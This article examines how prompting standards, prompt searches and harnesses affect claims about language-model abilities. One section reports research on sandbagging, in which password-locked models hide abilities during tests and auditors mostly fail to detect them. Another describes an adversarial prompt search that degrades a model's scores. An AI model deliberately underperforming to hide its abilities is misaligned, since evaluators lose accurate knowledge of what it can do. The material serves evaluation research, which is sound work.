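In a more recent proof, *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) found a system prompt that made Llama 4, an open model from Meta, apply all 1,857 rules of a similar system. They then got untrained networks with random weights to apply all the rules too. These networks can't follow instructions, so the researchers trained a codebook that translated the rules' symbols into inputs the network happened to handle correctly. Much of the information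 about the rules presumably went into the codebook.

Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that when a language model fails at a task a computer can do, people can in principle blame the prompt. This is true in their sense, but it doesn't help compare models, because it applies equally to Llama 4 and to any stronger model that passes the same check. They suggest asking instead about a model's "programmability", meaning how easy it is to find a prompt that works. That question is more useful, since training clearly makes a model easier to instruct in ordinary language. But an expert may easily find a prompt that an ordinary user could not, so a tester still has to decide whose effort counts.

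Models also differ a lot when they all get the same procedure. In *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines*, Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler (2026) gave four models a seven-step method for carrying out one move of any Turing machine. They tested the models on 116 randomly generated machines that stopped after 8 to 128 moves, and ended each run at a model's first mistake.

Accuracy fell sharply after about 20 moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the oldest of the four models, did best, but fewer than a quarter of its longer runs were still correct after 60 moves. A model that got each move right about 97.7% of the time would do about as well (0.977⁶⁰ ≈ 25%). GPT-5.4 did worse, but it may have reasoned less, since Lima and colleagues used the default settings and it wrote much less per run than Gemini. Gemini runs that kept the full conversation cost $1.71 each on average, while a short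 Python program can do the same computation almost for free.

This doesn't contradict the proofs. In the proof for Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model saw only two symbols of the tape at a time, and the researchers could check every case. Lima's team had the models write out the whole tape after every move, which gave them many more chances to make a mistake. Those models were also a few months to more than a year behind the best available in December 2026, and the newer models would probably complete more moves before making a mistake.

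So the best-prompt standard is empty unless it comes with limits. These limits are conditions of the test, so adding them brings the standard closer to the stated-conditions standard. The remaining disagreement is about which limits to choose.

### Limits on length and time

A cap on the length of the prompt is the easiest limit to enforce. The market *Can LLM generate a Lonpos puzzle solution before the end of 2025?* on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on predictions, has a cap of 300 words. Lonpos is a toy in which the player builds a pyramid from pieces made of joined beads. According to the market's rules, the cap is there to make sure the model does the reasoning, and a good prompt is like explaining the game to a child, with a short description and a picture.

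Besides the cap, the creator's rules exclude prompts that give the shape of every piece or ask the model to write a program that tries all the possibilities. Excluding the shapes is questionable, because a person who picks up the toy can see and feel them. A model working from a picture may misread a piece and fail for a reason that has little to do with solving puzzles.

Three hundred words can also contain a lot of help. Taelin's rules and the bracket-matching shortcut for his puzzle would both fit. A word limit can exclude a long list of answers, but it would still allow many good methods because they are short.

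A cap on the prompt is also of little use without a cap on the model's working. Suppose someone tells a model to "write out every possible proof in order of length, check each one, and stop at the first that proves the theorem." Without a time limit, this short prompt would count as successful, because a model that followed it without error would eventually find a proof of any theorem that has one. But with 50 different symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of 100 symbols to check, so no model could finish. Taelin's contest avoided this problem by also capping the reply at 32,000 tokens.

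### Fresh problems

A tester can also choose the problems after the prompt is final. Taelin's contest did this with random puzzles, so listing answers to a few hundred of them in the prompt was useless. The Lonpos market has a weaker version of this safeguard. A single solution could easily fit in 300 words or turn up on the internet, so the creator later added that a successful model should be able to produce at least ten solutions on request.

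Fresh problems are a good defence against prompts that list the answers, even quite long ones. But the tester needs a supply of problems larger than the prompt could cover. Random seven-symbol puzzles would be fresh, since nobody would know which ones would come up, but a prompt of 230,000 tokens would still contain all the answers.

Many useful tasks don't have a large supply of test problems. A program can generate millions of A::B puzzles, but nobody can generate millions of realistic legal disputes with reliable answers. Testers in fields like law usually have a few hundred problems and must keep them secret.

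The worry about copying doesn't apply to unsolved problems. When GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, nobody could have put the proof in its prompt, because nobody had one. Someone could still have suggested a promising approach, so the length of the prompt can still matter.

### Charging for the information in a prompt

Under a cap on length, a page of encouragement counts the same as a page of answers. A more exact method would count the bits of information a prompt supplies. One bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

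*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes such a measure for fine-tuning. It estimates how many bits of information about a task the training stores in a model's weights. The aim is to distinguish fine-tuning that brings out an ability the model already had, which may take very little data, from fine-tuning that teaches the model something new. You can't tell these cases apart from scores alone, because the models may start with the same score and both may improve.

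The measure isn't designed for prompts, which leave the weights unchanged. But it is easy to work out the most information that a prompt could contain. A prompt of L tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of V different tokens, can hold at most

L × log₂ V bits

Taelin's limit of 8,000 tokens allows a prompt to hold about 133,000 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. That is about 8 bits for each seven-symbol puzzle. A seven-symbol puzzle has 1,252 possible answers, and picking one out takes at most about 10 bits. In theory, a prompt within the limit could therefore contain a large part of the answer list in compressed form, though a model would have trouble reading it. For the twelve-symbol puzzles, the limit allows less than a hundredth of a bit each, so the prompt could contain almost nothing about any particular answer.

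The same calculation supports giving text-davinci-002 credit for its score with the prompt "Let's think step by step". If the sentence takes six tokens, it holds at most about 100 bits. That is far too little to contain the answers to hundreds of word problems, so the model must have supplied nearly all of that information.

Counting bits works much less well for hints. Suppose an olympiad problem has eight plausible approaches and only one works. A hint that names the right one supplies only three bits, since 2³ = 8. But choosing the approach may have been the hardest part, and a model with the hint may solve a problem it would otherwise have failed every time. The number of bits measures how much text the help needs, not how much work it saves. Counting bits can therefore expose a hidden answer list, but it can't replace METR's judgment about whether a hint is specific to the task.

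### The same instruction for people and models

Another approach is to compare the prompt with the teaching a person would get. Manifold's *Will there be any text-based task that most humans can solve* was about whether, at the end of 2024, there would still be a simple reasoning task that most people could do but no leading language model could. Its creator, Benx, wanted the comparison to be as fair as possible.

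A task qualified if a motivated child could understand it within 15 minutes and do it with pen and paper. People would get an hour of private lessons from an expert. Models would get "the best prompt anyone can find", as long as it fitted in the context window. The models could write out their working, but not run code or use the internet.

Benx also described a proper test. After the lesson, each person would get five problems and 15 minutes for each. If at least half the people solved three or more, the task would count as one that most people can do. A model would pass if somebody found a prompt that got it to solve three fifths of the problems. Benx didn't expect anyone to run such a study, so in practice the market depended on the judgment of its users.

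One of them objected that a pass mark of three fifths was much too low. Their company had tried using a language model to interpret date ranges. It got about 80% right at best, but they needed 99%. They were confident that an average person with clear instructions could reach that.

Benx had already pointed out that a task can include its own accuracy requirement, such as solving ten out of ten easy sudokus. A model that solves each problem 80% of the time, independently of the others, has a 94% chance of getting at least three out of five right, but only an 11% chance of getting ten out of ten. Someone who solves each problem 99% of the time has a 90% chance of getting all ten.

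The instruction wasn't equal either. A teacher who talks for an hour at 150 words a minute says about 9,000 words, while a context window of a million tokens can hold dozens of times as much. Each student got one lesson, whereas Benx was willing to wait a few weeks while any number of people looked for a prompt, and only the best result would count. Students had an advantage too, because a teacher can correct a mistake straight away.

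Under Benx's rule, a model's prompt could contain the whole seven-symbol answer list. Students couldn't bring the list with them, and none could memorise its 16,384 answers in an hour. The model might then win without following the rules of the puzzle.

Another commenter asked whether the person and the model could get the same prompt, and suggested 2,000 words as a possible limit. This would solve the problem of the list of answers, since a person could look them up too. But the best explanation for a person may not be the best one for a model. A person may learn more from a diagram, and a model from a long series of worked examples in a fixed format. It would probably be fairer to write a separate prompt for each, with the same limits on length and preparation time, and test both on fresh problems.

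Benx kept the original rule in a later Manifold market about the end of 2026, *Will there be any simple text-based task that most humans can solve*. Traders at one point put the chance that such a task would still exist at 64%, compared with 95% at one point in the earlier market. These figures come from bets, not measurements, and the traders may have disagreed about which tasks qualified.

Giving a model only the instruction a human student would get makes sense if the question is whether models learn as well as people do. It is a poor limit for safety tests, because an attacker can paste in a 300-page technical manual that no student could learn in an hour. A tester worried about attackers has to let the model read the manual too.

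## What a search for prompts proves when it fails and when it succeeds

A tester who has settled how long a prompt may be and what help it may contain still has to look for a good one. Suppose the tester writes 300 prompts for a task and the model fails with every one. If a share p of the prompts this tester might write would work, the chance that 300 of them all fail is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If 1% of the prompts a tester samples from would work, the chance that 300 random tries all fail is about 4.9%. After 300 failures, the tester can therefore be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such prompts work. Dividing 3 by the number of tries gives approximately the same limit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gets almost the same number of tries, calculating that 299 harmless replies are needed to rule out a 1% rate of harmful ones with a 5% risk of error.

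But this limits the share of prompts that work, and under the best-prompt standard a single working prompt is enough. The limit also applies only to prompts like the ones the tester writes. Someone who tried 300 rewordings of the same arithmetic question on text-davinci-002 might never have thought to ask for step-by-step reasoning.

A failed search can be good evidence that a model lacks an ability if the search would probably have succeeded had the ability been there. If a search has probability a of succeeding when the model has the ability, and never succeeds when it doesn't, then a failure multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 1 − a. If the odds were even beforehand, a failed search leaves a 47% chance that the model has the ability when a is 10%, and a 9% chance when a is 90%.

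Kaur compares a strong method of getting harmful output with fixed test prompts. Suppose the method has a 90% chance of working on a dangerous model and a 10% chance on a safe one, while each fixed prompt gets harmful output once in 1,000 tries from the dangerous model and once in 2,000 from the safe one. One failure of the method is then as strong a sign of safety as about 4,400 harmless replies to the fixed prompts. A few failed attempts by skilled people can therefore be stronger evidence of safety than thousands of harmless replies to routine prompts.

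Estimating *a* is difficult because testers don't normally know which abilities a model has, so they can't count how many their search missed. Some researchers have got around this by building models with known abilities and then trying to find those abilities.

### Models that need a password

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The usual password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. The researchers first measured what each model could do with the password, then tried to recover that performance without it.

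They count a model as having an ability if it shows the ability under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the ability itself. If the ability is translating French words, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary. A password-locked model has the ability by this definition, because the password doesn't contain information about how to solve the problem. A tester who doesn't know the password could easily write 300 prompts without finding it.

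Prompting alone didn't always unlock the model. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the researchers trained the locked model to keep giving weak answers even after a correctly answered example, so adding one to the prompt didn't help. But this isn't a fair test of the cleverest prompts, because the team hadn't tried to make its models resist them.

Fine-tuning worked much better. For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. One demonstration is far too little to teach a model to program, so the training must mainly have brought out what the model could already do. On MMLU, recovering the performance took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a program.

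The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from a weaker model, the locked models stayed below their full ability no matter how many of those answers they trained on. They noted that this weakens the conclusions of some real safety tests, such as Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

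The team also tried training without demonstrations by rewarding the model for correct answers. This often worked for programming. It worked less well for mathematics when the locked model had learned to imitate a very weak model, because the locked model then produced too few correct answers to reward.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made the test harder by having one team make some models sandbag (conceal abilities during a test) and another team try to identify them. The first team prepared five models, two of which did worse on certain tests unless given a password. The second team had 160 person-hours to identify those two by reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly,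 still slightly worse than guessing.

Yet fine-tuning on one correct demonstration from the relevant test restored the full performance of every locked model. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so the second team couldn't tell from a higher score whether a model had been sandbagging.

A safety tester may not need to know why performance rose after fine-tuning, since either way the model can do the task after a tiny amount of training. The reason does matter for the best-prompt standard, because success after fine-tuning is good evidence of an ability but doesn't prove that some prompt would have worked on the original model.

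No method was best for every way of hiding an ability. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that five examples in the prompt beat fine-tuning on password-locked models but did worse on models with abilities hidden in another way. A success rate from one kind of locked model is therefore only a rough guide to a. Abilities that nobody hid on purpose may also be harder to bring out, because researchers usually train locked models to be good at the task they hide.

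### When a failed search can limit the risk

According to *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a test of behaviour alone can't set an upper limit on a model's ability unless the model cooperates. A model that can do a task may also be able to behave exactly like one that can't. So anyone who argues that a model is safe because a search for prompts failed has to defend further claims.

Testers usually can't let a model carry out a real attack, so they use substitute tasks, which have to be similar to the harmful task or consist of easier parts of it. If a model can't complete the easier parts, it probably can't complete the whole task, but failure on an unrelated puzzle is weak evidence that it can't do the parts or the whole.

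The people doing the search also have to be at least as capable as the people they stand in for. They have to repeat the search from time to time because prompting methods keep improving. Repeating it only helps if the developer can still restrict the model after a bad result.

Finally, the tester has to show that the model wasn't holding back. One way is to argue that the model isn't capable of sandbagging, or that its scores follow the trend set by earlier models. The other is to train it to do its best, which requires three things:

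- The training has to include tasks on which the model would hold back.
- Its scoring has to penalise weak answers. This gets difficult if the model's best work is better than its graders can recognise or demonstrate.
- The penalty has to change what the model does.

The password experiments include failures of each kind. Taylor and colleagues found that demonstrations from tests on which a model was not underperforming did not improve its performance on the others. In the experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues, training a locked model on a weaker model's answers rewarded it for imitating those answers, not for doing its best work. When a locked model almost never solved a mathematics problem, training that rewarded correct answers had very few to reward.

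### When luck picks the prompt

By Gwern's principle, one good result can prove that a model knows something. A benchmark score is harder to interpret because it is an average over many questions and depends partly on luck. If a tester tries many prompts and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will usually reflect good luck as well as the quality of the prompt.

Take 100 prompts that would each get exactly 60% right in the long run. The tester tries each of them on 50 questions. Individual scores will vary around 60% with a standard deviation of

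√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 6.9 percentage points

The highest of 100 such scores is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, or 77%. The winning prompt would score only about 60% on new questions, though the tester may conclude that it added 17 points.

The error grows with more prompts and shrinks with more questions. With 1,000 equally good prompts, the best score would be about 81%. With 100 prompts and 500 questions, it would be about 65%. These figures assume that the prompts succeed and fail independently. In practice, an easy question is easy under most prompts, which makes the error somewhat smaller.

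Even when a prompt's score is accurate, researchers can also understate how many labelled examples it took to get that score. In 2020 and 2021, several papers reported that language models could learn a task from a few examples, but the researchers had often used many more labelled examples to choose the prompt's wording. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) examined how well the models would do if researchers had only those few examples.

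One study tested nine models, up to the largest GPT-3, on completing facts such as the birthplace of Dante. Each of the 41 kinds of fact had about 12 candidate prompts and five labelled examples. One way to choose a prompt was to hide one of the five examples, see how well the model predicted it from the other four, and repeat this for each example.

Prompts chosen using only the five examples scored 5 to 7 points lower than the best prompt, which the researchers found using extra labelled data. The chosen prompts achieved only 20% to 40% of the possible improvement over an average prompt. For most of the models, the chosen prompt had only about a 56% chance of beating the average, barely better than picking at random.

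Perez and colleagues seem to have chosen the best prompt using the same questions they scored it on, so a little of the 5 to 7 points may be luck, but their main point holds. If a researcher uses hundreds of labelled questions to find a prompt with five examples, the score may be a fair measure of what the model does with that prompt, but it doesn't show that five examples were enough. A similar objection applies under the no-help standard, because the people who labelled the extra questions contributed to the result.

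### Letting software search

Software can now write and test prompts much faster than people can. A well-known example is GEPA, from Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*. It starts with a simple prompt and repeats these steps:

1. Run a prompt on a few training questions, and record the model's reasoning along with any feedback, such as error messages.
2. Have a language model read the records, work out what went wrong, and rewrite the prompt.
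3. Try the new prompt on the same few questions. If it does better than the old one, score it on a larger set of validation questions.
4. Choose the next prompt to revise from those that got the best score on at least one validation question.

The fourth step keeps the search from getting stuck on small changes to one idea, which might happen if GEPA always revised the prompt with the highest average score. A prompt with a mediocre average may be the only one that handles a certain kind of question, and GEPA can build on it.

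GEPA returns the prompt with the best validation average when the budget runs out. The researchers scored that prompt on test questions that the search had not used. Across six tasks, including contest mathematics and questions that need several documents, the average score rose from 53.0% to 65.2% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 45.2% to 54.9% for the smaller Qwen3 8B.

These gains can't come from lucky selection, because the test questions were new. Prompts written for Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9 points without any changes, so they must have contained advice about the tasks, not just wording that suited one model. The search took between 1,839 and 7,051 trials per task, each a single run on one question. Most trials were used to score prompts and choose between them, and the rest to find out how to improve them.

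A simpler search can do nearly as well. Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, had a model write a prompt after seeing a few random examples, scored the prompt on validation questions, and repeated this, keeping the best prompt. The method involves no analysis of failures. On the same six tasks with GPT-4.1 mini, it and GEPA both averaged 61.1% on test questions, up from 50.2% with the original prompts. The simpler method averaged 1,761 trials per task and cost $7.70, compared with 3,936 trials and $11.34 for GEPA. GEPA did better on some tasks that needed more reasoning, while the simpler method did better on following instructions.

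Chen also reported how the winning prompts scored on the questions used to choose them. The results for two of the tasks, a test of following precise instructions (IFBench) and a mathematics contest (AIME), show how misleading those scores can be:

| Task and model | Original prompt, test questions | Chosen prompt, validation questions | Chosen prompt, test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench, GPT-4.1 mini | 48.1% | 96.7% | 51.5% |
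| IFBench, Qwen3-8B | 38.6% | 88.3% | 43.9% |
| AIME 2025, GPT-4.1 mini | 40.0% | 80.0% | 48.0% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B | 47.3% | 66.7% | 55.3% |

The search raised GPT-4.1 mini's score on new IFBench questions by 3.4 points, although its performance appeared to double when judged by the validation score alone.

Chen calls this a winner's curse, but luck probably explains only part of it. Judging by the number of trials, the IFBench search probably compared about 20 prompts on about 30 questions. If every prompt were truly 50% accurate, the luckiest would score about 67%, not 97%, so the validation questions were probably also easier than the test questions. The AIME search with GPT-4.1 mini seems to have used about 15 questions. With so few, luck alone could have produced a score above 70%, so it may explain most of the gap in that search.

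More searching can produce a worse prompt. When Chen tripled the number of trials on a set of mathematics problems, the winning prompt's validation score rose but its test score fell. A much larger search did help on a task that involved checking facts against several documents. A tester needs new questions to tell whether more searching has helped or hurt.

Other recent work suggests that small searches bring modest gains. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), the chosen prompt typically beat the average of the search's leading candidates by only 1.7 points on unseen questions. When trials are scarce, it may be better not to search repeatedly. *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026) describes an alternative that uses fewer resources, in which an agent studies a fixed set of past runs and writes a prompt in one step, though repeated search should catch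 up as the number of trials grows.

A search needs separate test questions when the claim is about how often a prompt will succeed in future, but not when the claim is only about the results the search found. Agrawal and colleagues also used GEPA to improve programs for an AMD chip, and gave it the very tasks it had to solve. GPT-4o's programs had used an average of 4.3% of the chip's capacity for a certain kind of calculation, even after up to ten rounds of revision. With GEPA, the average rose to 30.5%. Measuring these particular programs is enough to show that they run well. Similarly, a working cyberattack found by a search is dangerous whether or not the prompt would work on another target.

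The researchers also ran GEPA in reverse, to search for harmless-looking prompts that would make a model fail. One such prompt cut GPT-5 mini's score on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%. It contained the instructions the model needed, mixed with facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. The model ended most of its replies with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of a number. A tester who used only that prompt would not have known that the model could solve most of the problems.

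### How to run and report a search

The best protection against a lucky prompt is to keep some questions out of the search. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government bodies, calls failure to do this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. It recommends dividing the questions into three sets with no overlap:

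- two to five questions for trying things out by hand and reading the replies
- about 70% to 80% for comparing prompts and settings
- about 20% to 30% for the final score, which testers shouldn't look at until they have finished choosing

The percentages are only a starting point, because a small final set removes the bias that comes from choosing the winner but can leave the result too imprecise to be useful. If a benchmark has 200 questions, a quarter of them gives a final set of 50, and a score of 60% on 50 questions has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 370 questions.

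The final set also loses its value if testers keep going back to it. If a team gets a disappointing final score, changes the prompt and tries again, after several rounds it is choosing prompts by their final scores. This brings back the error that the split was meant to prevent, and the team then needs new questions.

A tester should also set a search budget and report it. A score of 77% from the only prompt tried means something different from a score of 77% that was the best of 100. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a comparison of search methods, gives every method the same number of trials, not counting the final test. Runs that crash or exceed their time and token limits score zero, so exceeding the limits can't improve a method's results. NAAIMES also asks testers to record the settings they tried and discarded, and the reasons for their final choice.

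The AI Security Institute's protocol adds checks before the search. Researchers set a baseline, choose a type of analysis, and run a small pilot study. They also check that test answers haven't leaked into the material they use for elicitation. Under the protocol, they then fix glaring failures and try every prompting technique that might help. This is a good way to find hidden abilities, but the more prompts a team tries, the more likely it is that the best one scored well by luck, and the more the team needs to test it on questions it hasn't used.

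The institute's researchers report negative results as well as positive ones, mainly so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. This also helps in estimating a, because a method's successes mean little without a count of its failures. A tester who wants to argue that a model lacks an ability could also run the same search on a password-locked model. If the search misses an ability the tester knows the locked model has, its failure on the real model is weak evidence that the real model lacks the ability.

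## How much prompting still changes results, and what that does to claims about models

Searching for a better prompt is worth the effort only if prompts still make much difference. In 2022, adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt greatly raised text-davinci-002's scores on word problems, so people would have judged the model very differently by its best prompt than by an ordinary one. If today's models did equally well with either, the best-prompt and ordinary-use standards would usually lead to the same conclusion.

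The gap has mostly closed for the wording of exam questions, but it is still large for some harnesses. The evidence in mathematics is mixed.

### Please, or else

*Prompting Science Report 1* (2025), by Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, tested whether being polite to a model helps. The researchers gave two non-reasoning models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the 198 difficult science questions in the GPQA Diamond benchmark. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question". They asked every question 100 times with each prompt.

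Switching between the two prompts changed GPT-4o's success rate on single questions by as much as 60 points, and each prompt did better on some questions. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 20 points in 100 tries, so the largest differences must be real. But the differences nearly cancelled out over the whole test, and nobody could have predicted which prompt would work better on which question.

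The standard for passing a question affected scores more than the politeness of the prompt did. GPT-4o's pass rate was about 18 percentage points lower when a pass required 100 right answers out of 100 than when it required a simple majority. Removing an instruction about answer format lowered the strict score by 9 points for GPT-4o and 12 for GPT-4o mini, but made no clear difference to the majority score. Removing it apparently made the models less consistent without reducing their knowledge.

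Some of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from how the answers are scored. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compared twelve prompt templates on seven models and found that rigid scoring methods often reject correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. When a language model scored the answers instead, scores varied much less between templates. Text-davinci-002's 12.8% on the coin-flip task was probably an early case of the same problem.

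### What is left when a model already reasons

HELM, a public comparison of language models from Stanford, typically tests every model with one fixed prompt. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), Aali, Mohsin and colleagues tried four other ways of prompting on seven of its benchmarks. These are the average scores:

| Model | HELM's usual prompt | Best of the five methods | Gain in points |
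|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8% | 60.4% | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 64.2% | 7.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8% | 69.8% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 65.9% | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4% | 66.2% | 4.8 |
| o3 Mini | 70.9% | 73.2% | 2.3 |

Nearly all of the gain came from asking for step-by-step reasoning, which raised the average across models from 61.4% to 66.2%. Software that then searched for better instructions and examples added only 0.1 points. O3 Mini, the one reasoning model in the group, gained the least, presumably because it would have reasoned anyway.

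The choice of prompt can distort a comparison between models. On MedCalc-Bench, which tests the calculation of medical values from patients' notes, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 34.0% to 21.0% with HELM's prompt. With the best prompt for each, Claude scored 35.3% and o3 Mini 34.7%. o3 Mini originally led by 13 points because it reasoned by default and Claude did not, and adding one instruction removed that lead.

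The prompt still affected O3 Mini's results, though. Its score on the GPQA science questions rose from 57.6% to 66.6% when Aali and colleagues kept HELM's instruction and changed only the layout around it. They don't explain the jump, which may have more to do with how the software read the answers than with the model's knowledge of science.

The clearest evidence that wording has stopped mattering comes from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from past tests with three very different prompts. The first asked for the answer. The second told the model it was an LSAT instructor with a perfect score and prescribed a method for eliminating wrong answers. The third demanded only a single letter. With these three prompts, GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 scored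 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%.

Scores this close to 100% leave little room for a better prompt to help. But two small models that scored around 60% hardly changed either, so this lack of room can't be the whole explanation. Turning off the thinking phase had more effect than a page of advice, lowering accuracy by up to 8 points in the two large models that allowed it.

A short test can also mislead readers about how much a prompt matters. On one exam of 77 questions, one of the small models scored 53% with the plain prompt and 70% with the prompt that demanded one letter. On the 1,037 questions, its scores with the two prompts were within a point of each other.

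Some tasks leave more to interpretation than exam questions, which have one right answer however the prompt is worded. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes an experiment in which models picked important genes from a set of borderline cases. Two similar instructions led to different choices from identical data, although each gave very stable results when repeated. The instructions differed slightly in emphasis, so the models may partly have been following instructions. Still, repeating only one of them would not have revealed that the choices depended on the wording.

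Tailoring a prompt to a loosely defined task doesn't always help. *More Reader Data or a Better Teacher?* (October 2026) used models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to rank the sentences that readers would highlight on a page. In a small exploratory check, a prompt written with those readers in mind didn't improve the results.

### Three harnesses, five models

In June 2026, Starace, in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, measured how much the harness matters when the model and the questions stay the same. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants, which have to search the web, read files and combine what they find. Starace used 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2), with three attempts at each, and ran five models in three harnesses:

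- ReAct, in which the model alternates between thinking and using a tool
- Planner-Actor-Rater, in which the model plays three roles: one divides up the task, one carries out the parts, and one reviews the work and can ask for changes
- Planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a complete plan without tools, and a fresh prompt then gives it the plan to carry out

The table gives the difference between each model's best and worst harness, leaving out runs that a software fault spoiled:

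| Model | Gap on Level 1 | Gap on Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 points | 6 points |

Before running the tests, Starace registered a prediction that stronger models would vary less. The Claude models fit this prediction on the easier questions, where the variation shrank steadily from Haiku, the weakest, to Opus, the strongest. The prediction failed on the harder questions, where Opus varied most, scoring 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater and 56% with ReAct.

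The harnesses behind the 28-point gap differed in their tools as well as in how they organised the work. The ReAct harness had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Opus did about equally well in the two harnesses with identical tools, so the tools may account for much of its gap. Gemini's Level 2 scores are a cleaner comparison because both harnesses had the same tools. It scored 86.0% with Planner-then-executor and 75.2% with Planner-Actor-Rater.

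The experiment also finished only 5,907 of its 6,255 planned runs, mostly because of a fault that affected Claude models when they fetched web pages. Counting the failed runs as wrong answers reduces Opus's gap on Level 2 from 28 points to 14. Leaving them out is fair if the fault was equally common on easy and hard questions, but it may have been more common on questions that need more web pages.

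Starace ran every model with reasoning off to save money. This probably exaggerates the value of a harness with a planning step, since a reasoning model can plan without one. But even at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 36 points higher on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness than with another.

GPT-5.5's gaps were small on both levels, so a strong model can be fairly robust. But nobody can tell from a score in one harness which models are robust. Starace suggests running at least one alternative harness, which is little work compared with the harm of publishing a comparison whose result was determined by the harness.

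### The prompt for the cycle double cover proof

Mathematics is the field where the most impressive results and the most elaborate prompts have appeared together. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which concerns graphs, or networks of points joined by lines called edges. A bridge is an edge whose removal would cut one part of the network off from another. The conjecture is that any graph without bridges has a collection of loops that together use every edge exactly twice.

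OpenAI published the whole prompt, about 700 words long, in *Prompt Used for “A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture”*. Its contents fall into four groups:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Task statement | Definitions of the terms, the exact conjecture, and a list of partial results that would not count |
| Effort | Spend at least 8 hours, don't return with a partial result, and don't answer that the problem is open |
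| Organisation | Use up to 64 agents, start with varied approaches, and drop those that get stuck unless someone has a new idea |
| Mathematical help | Assume that a proof exists, consider about ten broad types of approach, and check for certain mistakes |

Nearly half of the prompt is about organising the agents, mainly to prevent them from all settling on the same attractive idea. A common way to fail at a famous conjecture is to reduce it to another statement that is just as hard to prove. The prompt therefore tells the lead agent not to let most of the others know which approach is currently favoured, and to share ideas only after each group has developed its own. Other agents are assigned to attack every proposed proof.

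The instructions about effort address a known habit of models. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that many mathematicians have seen models try to avoid a hard problem by pointing out that people have failed to solve it. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told the magazine that most of the prompt was there to get the model to "actually put in the effort needed".

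For mathematical help, the prompt lists algebraic methods, induction, flows and several other types of approach but recommends none of them, so it gives away less than a hint to use induction on a particular olympiad problem. The instruction "Assume that a proof exists" steers the model away from looking for a counterexample. OpenAI had no proof when it wrote this, so it guessed correctly, and the instruction may have worked mostly as encouragement.

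The list of mistakes is more specific. It includes warnings that a route passing along the same edge twice can look like a loop without being one, and that simplifying a graph can create a bridge, in which case the conjecture no longer applies to it. Someone who knew the subject must have supplied these warnings, or at least approved them. They would count as task-specific help under METR's rule, though they help a model reject bad proofs rather than tell it how to find a good one.

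A strict tester would want to know whether the model could have found the proof without the warnings. The published prompt doesn't show that, or how much the 64 agents mattered. The warnings and the agents don't affect the verdict under the best-prompt standard, but they do under the ordinary-use standard, because few people would write such a prompt or pay for up to 512 agent-hours (64 × 8) on one problem.

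### One problem, one prompt

Three months earlier, Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, had solved an open problem with almost no prompting. He gave GPT-5.4 Pro a question by the mathematician Paul Erdős about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Erdős had defined a score for such sets and guessed that the highest possible score approaches one as the numbers in the set get larger. Price entered only the problem statement, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* that the model found a proof in about 80 minutes.

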